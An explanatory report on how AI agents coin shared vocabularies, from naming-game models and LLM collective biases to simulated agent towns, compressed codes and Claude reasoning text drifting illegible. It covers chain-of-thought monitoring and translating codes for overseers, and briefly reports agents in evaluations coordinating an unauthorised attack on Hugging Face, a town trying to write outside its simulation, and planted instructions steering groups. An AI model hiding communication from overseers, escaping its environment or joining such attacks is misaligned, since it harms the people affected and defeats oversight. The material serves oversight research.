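Words also changed as the board did. In a group of 20 agents, "xu" was at first the main word for a range of green. After about 5,000 games, the board changed so that "xu" could fit two objects at once, and games that used it began to fail. The word "fepi", which covered the same range but had fewer competing meanings, replaced it. Anyone who had written a dictionary of the agents' words before the change would have had to revise it.

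Over four months, nearly 2,000 agents played 400,000 games and created 8,000 words and 500 concepts. Eight words accounted for about 80% of use, among them "wogglesplat" for left and "gorewa" for top. Agents at the different sites generally succeeded in 70–80% of games during the first half of the experiment. Members of the public could teach the agents words, but this did not always make the language easier to understand. A few days after the launch, Steels noticed that "green" apparently meant red. This would have misled English speakers more than an invented word, because they would have assumed they knew what "green" meant. Steels began teaching his own agents "rouge" instead, and it later became one of the eight dominant words, with its French meaning.

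### Sharing a colour word and sharing a colour

In *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* (2005), Steels and Belpaeme used simulated agents to study how a group comes to share categories as well as words. They chose colour because it varies continuously, so agents can divide it in many ways. Each agent had one module for forming colour categories and another for linking them to words. According to *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023), no division of the colours counted as correct.

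*Cultural Evolution of Categorization* (2018) summarises the results for agents that acquired their categories in different ways. Agents that learned alone formed categories that did not closely match each other. Agents that also had to agree on colour names while learning developed strongly similar, but not identical, categories. Agents within a population agreed completely only when simulated genetic evolution shaped their categories, and separate populations still evolved different ones.

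Talking brings agents' concepts closer together, but the pressure to converge fades once they understand each other well enough to succeed. Convergence also requires feedback. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (2020) demonstrates this with two small humanoid robots and a set of coloured toy monsters. When the robots invent and copy words but do not adjust them afterwards, their categories never align and their vocabularies become enormous.

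Agents that run on copies of one neural network may agree with each other perfectly because they inherited the same categories. As the result for genetic evolution suggests, this agreement would not show that they also agree with people, who are in effect a separate population.

In a later model by Puglisi, Baronchelli and Loreto, agents develop many fine categories for telling things apart and a much smaller set of word categories that group these together. The agents share only the word categories, so an observer who learned the whole shared vocabulary would still not know all the distinctions an individual agent could draw.

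These studies have limits as models of human language. Jameson, in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, objects that the colour simulations leave out much of the variation in how people perceive colour. Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, argues that colour categories are unrepresentative and that language is more than naming. In his view, language's great advantage is that people can learn a category through instruction instead of trial and error. A Talking Heads agent that had confused "lower" with "left" could not ask for a definition and had to wait for a scene that exposed the mistake. If agents can define their words, they and the people who oversee them have another way to find such mismatches.

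### The minimal naming game

To study how agreement spreads, researchers have simplified the problem by removing the categories. In 2006 Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, analysed a game in which agents have to agree on a name for a single object, and everyone already knows which object it is. Each agent has a list of words, empty at the start. In every game, a randomly chosen speaker meets a randomly chosen hearer, and they follow three rules:

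- The speaker picks a word at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
- If the hearer does not have the word, the game fails and the hearer adds the word to its list.
- If the hearer has the word, the game succeeds and both agents delete all their other words.

Here is how a group of four agents, A to D, might reach agreement:

| Game | Speaker and hearer | Word | Result | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
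|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | bako (new) | Fails | bako | bako | empty | empty |
| 2 | C to D | timu (new) | Fails | bako | bako | timu | timu |
| 3 | B to C | bako | Fails | bako | bako | timu, bako | timu |
| 4 | D to A | timu | Fails | bako, timu | bako | timu, bako | timu |
| 5 | C to A | bako | Succeeds | bako | bako | bako | timu |
| 6 | B to D | bako | Fails | bako | bako | bako | timu, bako |
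| 7 | A to D | bako | Succeeds | bako | bako | bako | bako |

Game 5 was decisive. C had two words and picked "bako" by chance, not because of anything about the words themselves. If it had picked "timu", three of the four agents would have been left with only "timu", which would then probably have won.

A group that keeps playing is certain to agree on a word eventually. From any starting point, one agent could by chance speak twice to each of the others and use the same word every time, which would leave everyone with only that word. This is very unlikely in any particular stretch of games, but its probability is never zero, and the group may reach agreement by a faster route first.

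Larger groups take longer to agree. With N agents, the number of different words peaks at about N/2, because on average half the agents have to invent a word in their first game. The peak total length of all the lists and the number of games needed for agreement both grow as N^1.5. A group 100 times larger therefore needs about 1,000 times as many games, or ten times as many per agent.

The exponent comes from the balance between words gained and words lost when the lists are longest. If each agent then knows k of the N/2 words, the hearer knows the speaker's word with a probability of about 2k/N. A failed game adds one word to the total, and a successful game removes about 2k, because both agents delete nearly all their words. Almost all games in a large group fail at this point, so gains and losses balance when 2k/N × 2k is about 1. This makes k proportional to √N, and the total for N agents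 proportional to N^1.5. Baronchelli and colleagues also found that the success rate after t games is about 3t/N². At the peak this rate is proportional to 1/√N, so the number of games needed to reach the peak is also proportional to N^1.5.

The change from confusion to agreement is also more abrupt in large groups. In a group of N agents, it takes a number of games proportional to N^1.25, which is a smaller share of the whole process as N grows. In a group 100 times larger, this share is about a third as big. Someone monitoring a large group would see most exchanges fail for a long time, then see one word take over fairly quickly.

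All this assumes that any agent can meet any other. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) compares other arrangements. If agents stand in a line and talk only to their neighbours, each needs to remember only a few words, but the time N agents take to agree grows as N³. If each agent has few contacts but short chains of contacts connect everyone, as in human social networks, agents still need little memory and agree about as fast as in a fully mixed group.

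### From people to language models

Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli tested the idea on people in 2015. Baronchelli (2026) describes the experiment in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, an essay that reuses the title of the 2006 paper. The researchers showed pairs of people the same face and rewarded them if they gave it the same name. Participants saw their partner's choice but not the rest of the group's. When anyone could be paired with anyone, one name spread until everybody used it. In more restricted networks, different local names could persist.

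In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a similar game with language models. A typical group had 24 agents, all running on the same model. The prompt gave each agent a list of ten letters in random order and asked it to choose one. Two partners each gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five games, including its partners' choices. The prompt described a long game with a single "Player 2" and did not mention a group, so it neither told the agents to seek general agreement nor indicated that it was possible.

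Groups of agents running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still settled on one letter by about round 15, with rounds counted across the whole population. Groups running on the older Llama 2 took longer. Agents also reached agreement in groups of up to 200 and with all 26 letters available.

Some letters won much more often than others, partly because individual agents already preferred them. With the whole alphabet available, agents overwhelmingly chose "A" in their first game, and the group then settled on "A". To look for other causes, the researchers limited the choice to Q and M, between which agents with an empty memory showed no statistically significant preference, and measured how often groups settled on M. They also tested how many "committed" agents it took to overturn an established convention by always using the other letter.

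| Model | Single agents choosing M in their first game | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

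The effect is clear for the three Llama models. Llama 3 agents very slightly preferred Q on their own, yet every group chose M. The evidence for Claude is weaker. Its groups split 26 to 14, and 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Claude groups also gave up one letter as easily as the other. The effect also depends on which names the agents choose between. When Llama 3 groups chose between F and J, they settled on F in only 24 of 40 runs, which is well within the range of chance.

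The bias comes from how agents respond to their history. After a success, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeated its letter, and after a failure it almost always switched to its partner's. This pattern favors neither letter, so there was still no significant preference after one game. The preference appeared after two failures. An agent that had failed with M and then Q chose M next in 85% of cases, while one that had failed with Q and then M chose Q in only 45%. Averaged over the most likely histories, the probability of choosing M in the third game was 56%. Because of that small advantage, agents encountered M more often and succeeded with it more often, until the whole group used it.

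The thresholds for overturning a convention varied just as much. Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which a committed minority of 25% was enough. Among the language models, a single committed agent out of 48 could turn a Llama 3 group away from Q. Llama 2 groups switched from M to Q only when two-thirds of the agents were committed to Q. Llama 3.1 groups that started with Q moved away from it without outside pressure. The exact figures depend on the set-up, since the Llama 3 groups were larger, had shorter memories and went through only three runs per test.

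### Why the size of the group matters

The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, so its figures should not be applied to newer systems. Later work suggests that the general problem is not confined to those older models. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), published in *PNAS* in 2026, examines a similar coordination game across a full range of group sizes. In its simulations, interaction can amplify a preference that single agents already have, create one that they lack, or override an existing one. The effect of group size is nonlinear and differs between models. Above a critical size, however, the simulations match the predictions of a deterministic mathematical model, in which the starting balance between the options determines which one wins.

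A developer who tests ten agents and then deploys a thousand may therefore get a different convention from the one in the test. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) suggests that group size may also affect which opinions agents settle on. It measured how strongly agents followed the majority in groups of 20 to 500, using three models, including GPT-5 mini. In larger groups, agents followed the majority about as strongly or slightly more strongly, while their own leaning towards one opinion tended to weaken. This probably made larger groups at least as likely as smaller ones to settle on an opinion that the agents would not have favoured individually.

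### What a person needs to understand

People can often ignore an arbitrary name. If two warehouse robots call the loading bay "wogglesplat", a customer waiting for a parcel does not need to know. An engineer who does can watch what the robots do when they use the word and write down a translation. Translating takes more work if the vocabulary keeps growing, as it can when agents coin words in open-ended simulated worlds, but it does not require access to the robots' internal workings.

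A translation may still fail in new situations, because the robots may use the same word for different concepts. The engineer could test for this by building scenes in which the word's likely meanings refer to different things, like the board with two shapes on the left. This shows which meaning each robot uses, if the engineer has thought of the right alternatives.

A collective bias is harder to find. Suppose a company has several hundred purchasing agents that need to agree on one of two equally good suppliers. An auditor tests a single agent many times and finds that it picks each supplier half the time. Yet the group chooses the same supplier whenever it starts over. Asking the agents for their reasons might not help, since each could truthfully answer that its partners were already using that supplier, which wouldn't explain why the group settled on it.

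An auditor could trace the bias in individual agents as Ashery and colleagues did, by giving them different histories and recording their choices. But two names and a memory of five games allow 1,024 possible histories, and ten names allow 10 billion. The auditor would also need to know how often each history occurs, which depends on the rest of the group. Llama 3.1 agents leaned slightly towards Q after one game, so a forecast based on those choices would have wrongly predicted that the group would settle on Q.

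The auditor would get better substitute evidence by running the whole group, at the size the company will deploy, many times from a fresh start. A handful of runs would expose a bias as strong as Llama 3's, but even 40 were not enough to determine whether Claude had one. The auditor also has to know which outcomes to compare. That is easy when the convention concerns two suppliers, but much harder when it concerns something nobody thought to record, such as which kinds of complaint the agents treat as routine.

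The company could also correct the outcome without understanding its cause, by adding agents that always choose the other supplier. It might need one such agent or a majority, depending on the model and the existing convention, so it would have to test this too. An attacker could use the same method, and Ashery and colleagues warn that malicious instructions planted in some agents might steer a whole group's conventions.

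## Words coined in simulated societies of language-model agents

In the naming game, the agents' only task is to agree on names. Emergence, an AI company in New York, instead put language-model agents in simulated towns with a government, live weather and real news. The agents coined expressions without being asked to name anything, and within days observers could not follow about half of what some groups wrote. Most of the expressions that observers have managed to explain stand for ideas people already have, although headlines announced a secret language when the company released the results in September 2026. The most important expressions do not always look strange.

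### Eight worlds for sixteen days

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for simulated societies and a first run with five worlds. Each world is a small town with places such as a town hall and a library, where agents exchange messages and pass rules by vote. Each agent has three kinds of memory: an automatic record of what it has seen and said, a diary, and notes on its relationships with the others. The platform uses existing models without retraining them, so a new expression can last only if agents keep encountering it in their memories and in one another's messages.

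The second run lasted 16 days and had eight worlds with ten agents each, according to the El País article *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026). Seven worlds each ran on a single model, and the eighth mixed several. *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a sceptical blog essay, adds that the agents in this run had an economy with a central bank and a reputation system.

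Observers recorded how many messages they could not understand:

| World | Share of messages observers could not understand |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Nearly 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Over 40% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | About 20% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | Below 5% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Below 5% |
| Grok 4.3 | None reported; the world collapsed on the fourth day |
| Mixed models | None reported |

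The Gemini, GPT and Claude worlds reached these levels within the first days, while the Qwen and Mistral worlds stayed below 5% for almost the whole run.

These percentages depend on the readers as well as the messages. The observers came to the conversations from outside, and a message that baffled them on day three might have been clear to someone who had read everything since day one. Some of the new expressions turned out to be easy to explain:

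| Expression | Where agents used it | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean null | GPT world | A verified absence of a signal, which itself counts as evidence | 863 |
| name-first | Claude world | Taking responsibility for a claim by attaching one's own name to it | 1,065 |
| cold read | Mixed world | A check by someone with no stake in the outcome, used to settle disputes | 1,472 |

A scientist would call a "clean null" a well-supported negative result, and a journal editor would call a "cold read" an independent review. Both are new labels for human concepts, so a one-line glossary entry is enough to make each understandable. SmarterArticles points out that a population with trust scores, and a standing it can lose, has more reason than most to develop a vocabulary for trust. These agents seem to have coined words for what their town rewarded, much as the planning robot described earlier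 got its symbols from the skills it had.

Of the expressions in the press reports, agents used "the ledger remembers" most often, about 5,000 times. It was a warning that the record of an agent's actions would count against it later. According to SmarterArticles, the agent that first used it ran on a Mistral model. If that agent lived in the Mistral world, the experiment's most popular coinage came from one of the two worlds that observers found easiest to follow. Humans can evidently still follow a group that coins a phrase and repeats it thousands of times, so the number of new expressions is a poor measure of how hard a group has become to understand.

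A message can be hard to understand because agents have compressed it into a code or used jargon with no clear referent. Agents can also give ordinary words local meanings, and readers may then misunderstand without noticing. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Compressed codes

The best evidence on compression comes from a controlled experiment in *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a platform for studying how language changes among language-model agents. Its main scenario concerns the Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that emits sounds and colours and is dangerously ill on Earth. Three of the researchers explain the set-up in *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post for Schmidt Sciences, the foundation that supported the work. A stranger who is with the alien but knows nothing about Veyru medicine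 has to describe the symptoms to a doctor. The doctor knows the medicine but cannot see the patient, and has to send instructions back. The Veyru gets worse while they talk, and the agents repeat the task over many rounds. The platform also includes a game of "Spot the Differences", in which agents under pressure also developed their own language.

In one experiment, agents that started in plain English shortened a full-sentence instruction over several rounds to "@D8fB", and the receiving agent still understood and acted on it. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a news report on the study, notes that nobody had told the agents to encode their messages and that they had no need to hide them.

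Codes like this appeared only when the agents were under pressure to communicate efficiently, had a "postmortem" between rounds in which they could discuss what had happened and agree on conventions, and ran on the most capable models. The postmortem probably matters because a sender cannot safely shorten a message until the receiver knows what the short form means. Agents in the naming game establish shared meanings by trial and error, but agents that can hold a meeting can agree that "D" will stand for a particular treatment.

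Agents that join later can learn a code just by seeing it in use, even if they are weaker models that could not have invented it. A company could try to prevent such codes by removing the time pressure or the debriefing, but this would probably work only before a code forms, because newcomers can learn an existing code without either.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the languages were compositional (the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts) and productive (agents could build new forms from existing pieces). Both properties make a code easier to learn. As a made-up example, suppose the doctor can prescribe one of eight colours, for one of the cube's six faces, for between one and nine seconds. That gives 8 × 6 × 9 = 432 possible instructions. An observer would need a dictionary of 432 entries if each instruction had its own arbitrary code, but only 8 + 6 + 9 =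 23 entries if the code had one character for the colour, one for the face and one for the time. With those 23 entries, the observer could also read instructions that no agent had sent before.

A message that is incomprehensible at first can still be fairly easy to translate, given enough examples of messages and what the agents did next. Since weaker models can learn these codes, an overseer could have a trusted model read along and translate, and could test it by having it predict from each message what the receiver will do. According to Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, however, newcomers take an active role in learning. A monitor that only reads transcripts cannot send a message to see how others respond, so it might learn more slowly than a new team member or miss some of the rarer forms.

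Whether anyone needs the translation depends on what could go wrong. If a doctor and a stranger save the alien every time, that is good evidence that their code works, but someone who has to find out why a patient died needs to read the messages. Schmidt Sciences adds the case of a person who has to take over from an agent partway through a task. That person must understand the next message and the earlier ones it depends on, and probably has no time to study a code.

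### Jargon with no clear referent

One DeepSeek agent wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Fernández de Lis lists this among the phrases that even the researchers could not decipher. SmarterArticles disagrees, arguing that the meanings of the phrase's parts can be worked out. Demurrage is a real term for a charge on holding an asset, and "can't be ghosted" is ordinary internet English.

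A better example from the same essay is a Claude agent's description of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The agents called independent reviewers "cold hands", by analogy with "cold read", so the phrase means that the paper survived three independent reviews and improved with each. A reader who knows the analogy can say exactly what the sentence claims and how to check it. But a reader can look up every word in the demurrage sentence and still not know what the valve is, what flows through it, or what would make the sentence false.

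Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang at King's College London, read the transcripts for the Guardian and compared them to *Finnegans Wake*. SmarterArticles quotes him describing the style as a mix of "poetic language, technical language and standard metaphor". This mix makes it hard to tell from a transcript alone whether a phrase means a lot or nothing. The agents' replies don't resolve this, because a language model can write a fluent reply to almost anything.

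Overseers could test whether a phrase they don't understand has a shared meaning by asking several agents, separately, which of a few situations it describes. If the agents choose the same one, the phrase has a meaning that observers have missed. If their choices look random, there is probably no shared concept, and a glossary entry would misleadingly suggest one. The method would be slow for thousands of messages, but overseers could reserve it for phrases that appear just before an important decision.

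Empty jargon may be harmless if it has no effect on what the agents do, since an overseer could then ignore it and still predict their behaviour almost as well. But a figure like 55% gives equal weight to empty phrases and meaningful ones, although only the meaningful ones contain information that the observers are missing.

### Ordinary words with local meanings

An observer who sees "@D8fB" can tell that they don't understand it. In *Neuralese in plain English* ("neuralese" usually refers to AI signals that people cannot read at all), Baronchelli (2026) draws attention to a case where observers get no such warning. Agents start with words that people recognise, and through use can give them a precise local meaning that a reader of the transcript would have to learn.

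The clearest demonstration is an experiment in which populations of ten agents played a guessing game about six objects with no distinguishing features. Agents running on Qwen models labelled the objects with words such as "red" and "green", although they had received no information about colour. In a follow-up with 20 new populations, pairs of agents from the same population agreed on the word for an object in 63% of cases over the last 20 rounds, compared with 16% for pairs from different populations.

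The objects have no features, so nothing makes object 1 in one population the counterpart of object 1 in another. The researchers therefore paired objects across populations in whatever way gave the most agreement. If two populations had used the same six words equally consistently and differed only in which object each word named, the pairing would have removed that difference. Agreement between them would then have been about as high as agreement within each population, which was 63%. It was actually a quarter of that, so the populations must have differed in the words they used as well as in how they assigned them.

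The figure of 63% also shows that the conventions were incomplete. More than a third of the time, two members of the same population used different words for the same object. A person using a dictionary of each group's most common word for each object would therefore still misread some messages.

The game is artificial, since real objects have features that would usually give agents a reason to call one of them red. But it shows more clearly than a richer setting would that a word's familiar meaning can contribute nothing to its use. "Red" worked as a name for one of six objects, and "Tuesday" would have worked as well. Similarly, in the Talking Heads experiment, "green" at one point apparently meant red.

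Observers in Emergence World could report the messages they failed to understand, but not those they misunderstood without noticing, so a message such as "pass me the red one" would count as perfectly clear. They followed more than 95% of the messages in the Qwen world, and Qwen agents were also the ones that used colour words for objects without colours in the other experiment. The two experiments differ too much to infer that the Qwen world was full of hidden meanings, but a low score for opacity is still weaker reassurance than it appears.

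Even some of the explained expressions carry this risk. In the theatre, a cold read is a performance from a script the actor has not rehearsed. A reader who knows that usage might take "passed a cold read" to mean that an agent had skimmed a claim once, when the agents meant that the claim had survived an independent check.

### Which names spread

An overseer does not have to learn every word that agents make up, because most of these words never catch on. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli, 2026), a study with Henry Price, followed newly coined names through 2,557,395 messages by 44,845 agents or accounts. The messages came from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. The towns appear to be from the second Emergence World run, since each had ten agents and agents in one town used "clean null".

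In every setting, agents coined many names, but only a few became shared. Agents more exposed to a name were more likely to adopt it, and adoption was highest near the agent that coined it. This is consistent with names spreading by contact, although agents near the coiner may also have been working on the same problem and so had more use for the name. In the towns and on Moltbook, shorter names caught on more often.

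Copying alone can make a name common, whether or not it is useful. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines agents that had to choose usernames on a wiki. They built names from capitalised pieces, as in "Sector61ScoutJan12", and only 6% of the pieces had never appeared in an earlier name. If a fifth of the last 30 names contained "Scout", a newcomer had about a one in five chance of using it too. In a simple model that reproduces this pattern, each newcomer builds a name from three pieces. For each piece, the newcomer either invents a new one, with a small probability ε, or copies one from the last 30 names. With ε at 6%, about one name in six would contain something new, since 1 − 0.94³ is 17%. The same model describes how people's first names go in and out of fashion. Because some pieces become popular by luck in this model, an analyst who looked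 for the purpose behind "Scout" might find none.

Names that let agents do something behave differently. In the towns, the names that reached everyone within hours mostly identified tools and proposals. One exception came when a town tried to write outside its simulation and a burst of naming followed. An overseer could in principle watch for such bursts by counting new names, without understanding any of them. Such a count would be a pure case of substitute evidence, but one episode in one town does not show how often bursts would occur for innocent reasons.

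Baronchelli reports that about half of the names that became widely adopted in Moltbook's first two weeks appeared again in April or later. A glossary from the launch would have remained partly useful if those names had kept their meanings, but their reappearance does not show that they did.

### The case against a "secret language"

The day after the report came out, the news broadcaster Euronews published *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). The El País headline went further and said the agents' motive was to shut humans out. A similar story circulated in 2017, when Facebook researchers trained two bots to negotiate with each other. The bots' messages drifted into repetitive strings because nothing in the training rewarded grammatical English. Baronchelli recounts that the researchers responded by keeping one bot fixed as a model of human dialogue,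 so that the other had to remain understandable to it. According to SmarterArticles, the press turned this into a story about engineers who shut down an AI in a panic.

"Secret" implies an intention to hide, but nobody has shown that the Emergence agents concealed their conversations deliberately, as Baronchelli notes in the September essay on naming conventions cited earlier. The El País article mentions episodes of deliberate deception in the simulation, but agents can deceive each other in plain English, and coining "name-first" deceives nobody. GlossoGen is stronger evidence against an intention to hide, because codes appeared there without any onlooker to hide from.

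This objection rebuts the headline but gives an overseer little reassurance. If codes arise simply because short messages take fewer resources to send, they can appear in groups with nothing to conceal, and training agents to be honest would not prevent them. An agent with something to conceal would also have a ready-made code and an innocent reason for using it.

Another objection is that the agents may only have been encoding English. SmarterArticles calls the Emergence expressions compression rather than a cipher, and most of the explained examples support this. The codes in GlossoGen are further from English. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe them as languages in their own right, with their own compositional structure, but a string like "@D8fB" began as an English sentence and may still stand for one, piece by piece. If every part of a code corresponds to an English word or phrase,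 a complete translation exists and people only have to find it. But if agents begin to draw distinctions that English has no words for, a translation will lose something, and people will have to learn new concepts as well as new labels. Neither experiment has clearly produced such a distinction.

Emergence ran each world only once, which limits what anyone can conclude about particular models. The gap between Gemini's 55% and Mistral's figure of under 5% might reflect a stable difference between the models, or an early accident that one group of ten built on. In the previous section, groups running on the same Claude model settled on different letters in different runs, and separate populations given the featureless objects likewise arrived at different words. Agents in a second Gemini world would therefore probably not talk about the same things in the same terms, but they might be just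 as hard to follow. Only repeated runs could show whether they were. Baronchelli concludes that the experiment shows such shared expressions can arise, but leaves open how reliably they do.

At first, outsiders could not check the language findings. In late September, SmarterArticles complained that Emergence had published settings and replays but not the full transcripts. The December study used its own methods and found shared names in eight towns, which eases this worry if they are the same towns as Emergence's. It did not repeat the count of messages that people could not understand.

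These objections do not undermine the distinction between observability and understandability, which SmarterArticles attributes to Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair. The company logged every message but could not understand many of them. It would have complied throughout with rules that require developers to keep records.

### When a name becomes part of a tool

An expression like "clean null" does little harm as long as agents only use it in conversation, because another agent can ask what the speaker tested. But Baronchelli describes an agent that wrote a software tool for grading claims and made CLEAN_NULL one of its possible results.

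Akkil and colleagues explain that an agent in Emergence World can write a new tool and propose it at the town hall. If at least 70% of the voters approve, the platform registers the tool and every agent can use it. Agents in the eight towns built 50 tools this way, and 29 of them were each used by at least eight of the ten agents in their town. When a tool includes a word that began as one agent's shorthand, that word can become part of how nearly everyone in the town decides what is true.

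To know what CLEAN_NULL means at that point, a person has to know what the tool counts as a proper test. Suppose a real effect shows up in 60% of tests. A tool that returns CLEAN_NULL after a single failed test will wrongly dismiss the effect 40% of the time. A tool that requires three independent failures will do so about 6% of the time, since 0.4³ is 0.064. Both would return the same code. If the town then used the result to decide which projects to fund, the number of failures the tool required would affect which projects got money.

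But building a word into a tool also makes it easier to check. Agents used "clean null" 863 times in conversation, and what it meant depended on how they understood it each time. An engineer can read a tool's source code and test it on claims already known to be true or false. The engineer needs to check only the tools that affect something important, not the rest of the town's vocabulary.

Words can direct action without any such definition, as they did in July 2026, when agents running in OpenAI evaluations took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Baronchelli's summary of an investigation by the evaluation group METR, about 1,200 agents shared over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. One agent first used the name RESETWATCH in a message about a reset, and a second agent then gave the name to a system that recorded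 each reset of their environment. Agents used HOLD and VETO to try to pause or block actions that affected shared infrastructure, and "owner" and STOP also came to affect what agents did. Baronchelli stresses that these conventions helped the agents organise the attack once it was under way but did not cause it.

None of these four words would have counted as opaque in an experiment like Emergence's, since anyone can read HOLD. But the word alone doesn't show which agents could issue it, which actions it covered, or whether the others would obey. An investigator can find out whether agents ignored a HOLD or hundreds of them stopped by comparing the messages with what the agents did in the following minutes. Baronchelli recommends reading agents' words alongside their actions for this reason. Someone who has to stop such a group while it is still working needs this comparison in advance, to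 know before typing HOLD whether the agents will treat it as an order.

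## Reasoning text that drifts away from human language

The agents in Emergence World wrote to one another, so at least one other agent had to understand what each wrote. Language models also write text that nobody else needs to understand. Before answering a hard question, a frontier model produces reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, in which it tries out ideas and keeps track of intermediate results. Developers use this text for oversight. If a coding agent's reasoning text contains a plan to tamper with a test, a second model reading it can raise an alarm before the agent acts. This works only if the text stays readable and is related to what the model is about to do. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee either condition.

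### Why nothing keeps the text readable

To turn a language model into a reasoning model, developers give it problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the program scores only the answers. Training then adjusts every token (a word or piece of a word) in each attempt according to that score. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a common version of the method, in which attempt i out of a group of G receives the weight

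Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G,

where R is the reward for the answer. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and three are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.375, so training makes every token in the right attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.625, and every token in the wrong ones less likely, with a weight of −0.375. If one right attempt reasons in clear English and another in a string of emojis, both get exactly the same weight.

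The formula doesn't favour emojis either, so it leaves the text free to drift. The text stays near English because the model learned to imitate human writing in an earlier stage of training. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls this a "natural language prior". It warns that training on outcomes might no longer encourage legible text, especially if developers greatly scale up that training. Some developers also penalise long reasoning, which encourages a model to leave out words or whole steps.

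Facebook's negotiating bots of 2017 showed the same drift on a small scale. They earned points for the books, hats and balls they won, and some of their bids degenerated into repetitions of "to me". In the same year, in *Translating Neuralese*, Jacob Andreas and colleagues used the name "neuralese" for the lists of numbers that neural networks passed to each other while learning to cooperate. These messages had never been language. They proposed that such a message and an English sentence mean the same thing if both lead a listener to the same beliefs. For example, if a message leads the network driving one simulated car to predict another coming from the left, "I'm coming from the left" is a good translation.

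OpenAI's reasoning model o3 produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A comment on the essay *The unintelligibility is ours* argues that this was drift and not an efficient private code, since an efficient code would not need to repeat a word. That is plausible but not conclusive, because a repeated word can serve as a pause or a marker.

### A card puzzle in Claude's training

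The best-documented recent case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model that differ in their safeguards. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning, used older Claude models to summarise them, and had researchers review the summaries. The most notable finding was that in "a few" training environments, the model's reasoning became illegible when it worked for a long time, filling up with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. The model typically returned to normal prose shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person.

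The drift was worst in a card puzzle environment. Near the end of training, the model's reasoning on the puzzle would start out understandable but become incomprehensible in most of the episodes with long reasoning. In the published excerpt, hyphens join nearly all the words, and the text includes card symbols, arrows, 17 skull emojis, the German curse "verdammt" and a long scream.

Someone who plays solitaire can still read parts of the excerpt. The puzzle appears to resemble FreeCell, in which a player moves cards between eight columns and can set a few aside in slots called cells. The excerpt mentions columns t1 to t8 and cards that are "celled". The string "{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL" evidently means that these three cards occupy all the cells. Elsewhere the model lists four cards that would need cells at the same time and adds four skulls, presumably because the plan fails with only three cells.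 When the cells are full, it gives a "chunk-cap" of 1, which matches the FreeCell rule that a player with no empty cell or column can move only one card at a time.

These are human concepts with private labels, like "clean null" in the simulated towns, but the text is far more compressed. A patient reader could probably write a glossary. An overseer checking whether the model is planning something harmful has less time, and this excerpt comes from just one attempt at one puzzle.

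Outside training, the problem was milder. In an audit of about 2,900 simulated sessions, a judge model scored the models on "illegible thinking", which Anthropic defines as "Un-human-like thinking text that is difficult to follow". Mythos 5 scored clearly higher than three earlier Claude models. Its text was usually dense or telegraphic, and only "on rare occasions" almost completely illegible. In one session, a Chinese word for "prove" appeared in the middle of an English sentence. Some pre-release users also found the model's ordinary writing hard to follow in places.

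Anthropic found little sign of deception in the training transcripts and no sign of "unexpected coherent goals". These findings are least reliable where the text is hardest to read, because a model that summarises transcripts is most likely to miss a bad intention in passages it can't follow. This hardly matters for the card puzzle, since anyone can check the moves. It would matter more if the model wrote this way while managing a company's servers.

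Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 mathematics and physics questions that have only a few known solutions, and checked whether its reasoning text included one of them. It did about as often as the reasoning text of other Claude models. From this and other tests, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 is probably harder to monitor than its recent Opus models, and about as easy as Mythos Preview or slightly easier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the model separately, expected it to be harder to monitor than Anthropic's other models. Anthropic attributes most of the difference between the two assessments to the choice of tasks and monitors.

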